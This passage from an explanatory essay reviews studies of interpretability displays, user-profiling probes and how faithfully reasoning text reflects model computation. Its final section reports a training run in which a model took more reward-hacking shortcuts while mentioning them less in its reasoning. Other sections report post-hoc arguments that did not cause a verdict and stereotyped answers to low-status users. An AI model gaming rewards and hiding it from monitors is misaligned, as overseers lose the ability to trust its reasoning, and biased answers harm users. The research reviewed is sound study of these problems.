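The direction comes from a second set of probes, called control probes. Chen and colleagues trained these on the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers. To test the probes, they wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each with opposite settings. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which kind of user, where guessing would be right half the time.

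| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probe | Answers matched to the right setting, control probe | Answers matched to the right setting, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% | 93% |

Some of the changes were disturbing. When the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

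These results show that the directions can change answers. They are weaker evidence about the bars, because the bars show the output of the reading probes, while the controls use the control probes. Pushing the model strongly along a direction also doesn't show how much it relies on that direction in an ordinary chat.

Removing a direction comes closer to answering that question. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without hints about the user, each ending in a request for five films. They took the average difference in activations as the direction for an attribute and subtracted it while the model answered. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the user's apparent race fell by 12.8 percentage points, while subtracting a random direction barely changed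 it. However, they subtracted five times the amount needed to remove the direction, so the result doesn't show the effect of removal alone.

The attributes were also hard to separate. The intervention significantly reduced films linked to the target attribute in seven of the 18 tests on conversations with hints about two attributes. Only three of those seven left films linked to the other attribute unchanged. A control labelled "gender" may therefore change other things too.

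Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't require the model to infer who the user is. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa, an African-American holiday, may get films about Black culture just because of the topic. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found more evidence for this in real conversations whose users had reported their own attributes. The topic of an earlier conversation predicted the model's later advice better than the user's demographics did. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups averaged about $360, but individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. If this holds more widely, a bar showing the user's gender could point to the wrong cause.

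### Nineteen people and three tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the dashboard with 11 women and 8 men, mostly students and researchers. Each person asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a different interface for each task. One was an ordinary chat window, one added the bars, and one added both bars and controls. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks but don't report randomising the order of the interfaces.

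After six turns of conversation, the bars for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 participants had degrees, and probably all were between 18 and 64, so a dashboard that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have averaged about 86%. The study therefore gives little evidence that the probes can infer these attributes in real users.

Averaged over all turns, the dashboard's accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but the sample is too small to establish a general difference between the sexes. One woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, and the dashboard classed her as a man with some schooling, which looks like stereotyping.

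A bar can accurately show what the chatbot infers about a user even when that inference is wrong. One man saw that the dashboard identified him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The bar correctly showed why the advice was unsuitable, so comparing the bars with users' real attributes doesn't measure how faithfully they represent the model's inferences. That would require checking whether the bars predict how the chatbot's answers vary, which the study did not do systematically.

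Participants were significantly more willing to use the dashboard in future than the plain chat window, and rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and to use the controls at 6.0. Nearly half found biased answers, often by trying out other identities. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three found they got more detailed answers as a man.

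These discoveries raised trust in the chatbot in some cases and lowered it in others. Ten people linked their trust to whether the bars described them correctly, but finding stereotyped answers often reduced it. Both reactions are understandable, though a correct guess about someone's age is a poor reason to trust advice on exercise. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions with the dashboard.

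### Wanting to see the profile and disliking it

Five participants were uncomfortable that the chatbot had estimated their demographics at all. One described "an uncomfortable element to think that AI is analyzing who I am". Seven worried about privacy, including the use of the estimates for advertising. One participant thought that a poor person might not enjoy having to correct a bar to show that they were poor. But people also valued the display because it showed them estimates that would otherwise stay hidden. One said that if the estimates were always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

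In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories and found a similar mixture of reactions. A separate program made the inferences from the chat text, so the study shows how people feel about being profiled, not what ChatGPT had inferred internally. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

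People objected to some inferences because they were wrong and to others because they were accurate. A control that only corrects mistakes would not help someone who wants to keep an accurate inference from advertisers. Participants rated their comfort with the chatbot's provider using an inference at 3.75, and with advertisers using one at 2.58. The dashboard by Chen and colleagues lets people change an estimate for the current conversation, but changing it does not control who can use it.

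### What a percentage cannot support

A bar reading "female, 73%" shows the probe's estimate of how likely the conversation is to belong with the invented conversations labelled female. Users could wrongly take it to mean that the model is 73% sure, that 73% of people who write like this are women, or even that the user is 73% feminine.

This estimate depends on how common each label was in training. A third of the invented users in the socioeconomic data were upper class, so the odds of that label were 1 to 2 before taking the conversation into account. Suppose a probe gives "upper class" a probability of 80%, and that this is correct for the training data. The odds are now 4 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied them by eight. If only 5% of real users are upper class, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the same evidence gives 8 to 19, or about 30%, but the bar would still show 80%.

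Real text may also differ from the invented conversations in other ways. The gender probe's balanced accuracy was 85% on comments by 3,044 Reddit users, compared with 94% on invented conversations. No such check exists for socioeconomic status because Chen and colleagues did not ask participants about it.

The categories are a problem too. The researchers first included a non-binary category, but removed it after finding that the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. "Male" and "female" have separate probes, so both readings can be low, but the dashboard still has no bar for non-binary users. Dividing everyone into lower, middle and upper class likewise makes a vague social judgement look like a measurement.

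A category for "no information" would only partly help. The 2025 experiments with stereotyped topics included one, but the age probes for Llama and Gemma still drifted towards "child" during neutral conversations. For a general audience, words such as "unclear" or "possibly female" would probably be less misleading than a percentage. The controls are also misleading, because setting a bar to 100% only adds a vector to the activations and doesn't make the model 100% confident.

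### Displays of the chatbot's own traits

Later displays for ordinary users have mostly described the chatbot instead of the user. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a circular chart of predicted traits, such as empathy and toxicity, before chatting. Each trait was scored along a direction, calculated as the average activation when a model showed the trait minus the average when it showed the opposite. The intended level of a trait explained up to 90% of the variation in its score, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up).

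People rated the chart's helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7. However, they revised their instructions no more often than the control group, produced similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust afterwards (5.6 against 5.1), but the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. If the chart raised trust without helping people predict or improve the chatbot, it would be another example of persuasive detail, like the detail that made the bar-exam model look fair.

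*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) had better results. In this study, 246 people each had two ten-minute chats with a chatbot, the first without a chart. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them no chart, a fixed chart or one that changed after every message. Everyone then rated the chatbot on six traits. Ratings were closer to the internal scores with either chart than without one (an effect of 0.36 standard deviations), and closer with the changing chart than with the fixed one (0.32). Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

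These gains are hard to interpret because the charts displayed the same scores that the researchers used to mark the ratings, so people with a chart had already seen the scale and some of the answers. One participant found the chatbot very kind and gave it the highest rating for empathy, while its internal score was negative throughout. The researchers counted this as a large error, although they agreed that the replies read as supportive. In the first session, people's ratings matched the scores less well after talking to the chatbot than before. The scores may detect something that isn't apparent in the text, or they may not measure what people mean by empathy. A fairer test would be to have people predict what the chatbot will do next and check their predictions against its replies.

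*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) adapts a chatbot to a user's preferences without estimating who the user is. One of its three interfaces has a slider that shifts the model's activations between opposite preferences, such as cheap and luxurious restaurants. A user can therefore ask for a cheap restaurant without stating their social class. Each slider changes only one preference, because steering too much can make the model unstable. In a study with 14 people, the interfaces showed some potential to match preferences better than written instructions alone, though participants disagreed about how much control they wanted.

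## Reasoning text read as an account of how an answer was reached

Few chatbot users see a chart or slider based on a model's activations, but many see reasoning text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, which researchers also call a chain of thought, before it answers. Chatbots often show these steps, or a summary of them, above the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models as ones that "show their working", like a pupil in a maths exam. The comparison is natural because the steps are in ordinary language, come before the answer and usually lead to it, and include remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" that a person might make on noticing a mistake. Writing the steps also makes the answers more accurate.

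A model produces its reasoning text one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. The text is therefore part of the computation. But each token also depends on a huge amount of arithmetic inside the network that the text doesn't show, so the sentences that look important may not be the ones that affected the answer.

Many users see only a summary of the reasoning text. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. A summary can differ from the original text, which adds another possible source of error.

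### Deleting one sentence

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning text influenced a later one. The text came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on 15 school maths problems that both solved correctly.

To measure influence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model write the later sentence again. Let q be the maths problem, T the text before the later sentence, and M the sentence that the model writes next. Then sentence c influences the later sentence if these two differ in meaning:

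M(q, T) and M(q, T without c)

The models always chose the most likely next token, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions on a ten-point scale. Scores of 2 or less counted as a change, scores of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers left out the cases in between. They never deleted the sentence just before the later one, because the model would write it again.

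In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks for his weekly total. Part of the way through its reasoning, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences had influenced this one:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
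- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number. The model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres when B was removed, presumably because the problem gives the distance, but when C was removed it began a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". Participants were shown this replacement as a hint.

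Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They got 29.0% right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who had a technical background or used AI often did no better than the others, and spending longer on a question did not help. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% for Qwen-3's.

Agreement between readers was not a reliable guide either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. According to the paper's results section, that answer was right 40% of the time, or on 10 questions. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.

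### What the deletion test measures

These results show that people are bad at predicting what happens when someone deletes a sentence. They are weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because deletion is an imperfect test of influence.

Deleting a sentence can fail to reveal its influence when the same fact appears elsewhere. The model may have taken the 60 metres from sentence B in its original run and from the problem when B was missing. Deleting either source alone would then change nothing, even though the model needed one of them.

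The test can also make a minor influence look important. Because the model always picks the most likely token, a tiny change in probabilities can lead to a different sentence, which may only change the order of the working. In a problem about discounted glasses, a model had worked out a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted its opening words, "Okay, let's see", it started to state the total instead of questioning it. The opening words affected whether the model stopped to check, but the $64 was already in the text. Most participants chose a sentence that calculated the discounted price, which is a sensible explanation of where the $64 came from.

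Deleting a sentence also creates text the model would not normally have written, much as partial dependence plots rely on rows that never occur in the data.

Levy and colleagues argue that readers must be able to identify these influences before they can treat the text as an explanation. That seems right for readers who want to know why a particular sentence appeared, but less clearly necessary for those who only want to know which method the model used. The experiment didn't test the second case, and it covered only simple maths problems and two models.

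### Judged and measured importance

Another way to measure a step is by its effect on the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is:

A = Q − V

Here V is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text before the step, and Q is the probability once the text includes the step. In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested that it might have made an error, and the two suggestions look equally important to a reader. The first did not change the probability, but the second led the model to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, so A was 0.42.

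Du and colleagues ran small Qwen3 models on 180 maths problems. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the smallest model's answers met this standard.

They then tested whether other language models could identify these steps by reading the text, but did not test people. The best judge without special training did better than chance, but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training judges on examples helped much more when the final answer was wrong. The table shows how many of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were actually consequential.

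| Final answer | Trained judges | Roughly the best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

One reason may be that the models often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end, which makes the decisive step easy to find. Du and colleagues also suggest that an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the idea that solved a problem. If the same is true of human readers, reasoning text is more useful for finding where a model went wrong than for learning what made it succeed.

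This measure has its own weakness, because it can give a score of zero to a step that the answer depends on. If a model can't solve a problem without a certain calculation but always writes that calculation, its chance of success is the same before and after the step. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know which steps changed the model's chance of success, not which ones are necessary to the argument.

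The same issue affects one of their broader conclusions. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% when reasoning mode was turned on. They infer that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the probability at the first step includes the benefit of all the reasoning the model is about to write, so a high probability there doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly without that reasoning.

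Consequential steps were less common on easy problems, including those in the collection Levy and colleagues used. Many of the influences in the deletion experiment therefore probably affected the wording or order of the working rather than the answer.

Du and colleagues also found a case in which the reasoning text could seriously mislead a reader. They gave a model 100 personal anecdotes whose authors most people considered in the wrong, and asked for a verdict. The model sided with the author 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time when the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The model usually wrote an argument that made no measurable difference to its verdict, and a reader who saw only the argument might take it for the reason.

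### Rearranging the text

Reasoning text can also be tiring to read. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, cite a small model that writes over 15,000 tokens on an average maths question. Their system uses a second language model to sort the text into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer) and summarise each one. One display shows the phases as coloured blocks that expand to show more detail. The other is a timeline on which longer phases take up more space. Both let the reader open the original text.

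Eighteen people recruited through a university mailing list used both displays and plain text, each with a different problem. The values in the table are medians, except for counts of people.

| Measure | Blocks | Timeline | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's summaries of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking (percentage points) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
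| People who found the step where the model became confident | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Mental and other effort (lower is better) | 12.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| People who correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Confidence in that judgement (1–5) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Perceived soundness of the reasoning (1–5) | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The displays made the task easier, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of them to plain text. The evidence that they improved comprehension is weaker. The biggest difference was in estimating how much of the text was checking, and it arose because the displays gave the answer directly. The timeline was worse than plain text for finding where the model became confident.

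People spent about the same time on each version, and their trust hardly differed. The study can't show whether the displays help people reject wrong answers, because the problems were so easy that nearly everyone judged the answer correctly. Felder and colleagues don't claim that the text matches the model's computation, but readers may assume that it does. One participant said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result".

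*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for errors in reasoning text. It checks factual statements against web pages and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from earlier statements. The display marks suspicious steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect.

On 13 pieces of reasoning text with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues prefer to catch more errors, even with more false alarms, because a missed error could force the user to search the whole text. This makes sense only if users check the flags instead of accepting them.

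Sixteen people from a university tried ReasonDiag on two problems. One participant traced a wrong answer through 97 steps to a faulty subtraction, where the model wrote that it needed to borrow from the thousands digit but did not reduce that digit. Another found that the model wrote "I'm not sure" when it introduced a baseball statistic, then later used it as fact. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was correct. One said that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

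Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag works better than plain text, but their study had no comparison group that used plain text. They report ratings and interviews, but do not report how many errors people found or how their trust changed when an answer was wrong.

Finding an error in the text is also different from finding out what drove the answer. ReasonDiag uses a language model to label which statements in the text support which conclusions, and it leaves out sentences that make no checkable claim, such as announcements of a plan. In the sprint example, it would therefore leave out "let me break this down step by step", even though deleting that sentence changed the text that followed. It would be more likely to link the 60 metres to sentence B, as a human reader would.

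Such a diagram can correctly show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the statements before it, which is a good reason to doubt the conclusion. But showing that the model reached the conclusion because of those statements requires an experiment on the model, such as deleting steps from its reasoning or restarting it partway through.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A written argument may help a doctor even if it doesn't describe the model's computation, because the doctor can check it against the patient's scan. This might give text an advantage over heatmaps, which added little to AI predictions in most of the medical studies. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of text with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description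 and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or to receive one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. These were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

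| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points, 95% interval) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| How often they followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

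The ranges in the last two rows give separate figures for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation, so there is only one figure.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list of five options (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors notice GPT-4's mistakes. The table supports this only in comparison with the list, because doctors who saw a diagnosis alone rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The researchers suggest that doctors who saw the list may have done worse because five named options discourage them from considering anything else.

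The step-by-step group also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 percentage points of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone. They point out that this second check removes the cases in which the advice could have made the biggest difference. The study is good evidence that step-by-step advice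 helped these radiologists, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from reading the reasons.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its diagnoses, but nobody tested whether the reasons it gave had produced them. The results therefore concern how useful the explanations are to a doctor, not how faithful they are.

### A penalty that changed the text

AI developers read reasoning text too, partly to catch models that cheat during training, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores their work instead of doing the task. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

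Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had become worse.

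A rough calculation shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise means it took 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So most of the fall in the wording could have come from the model writing less about each shortcut.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The penalised run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the text would have caught many of them. But if the reasoning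 mentioned no shortcut, that was much weaker evidence than at the start that the model hadn't taken one.
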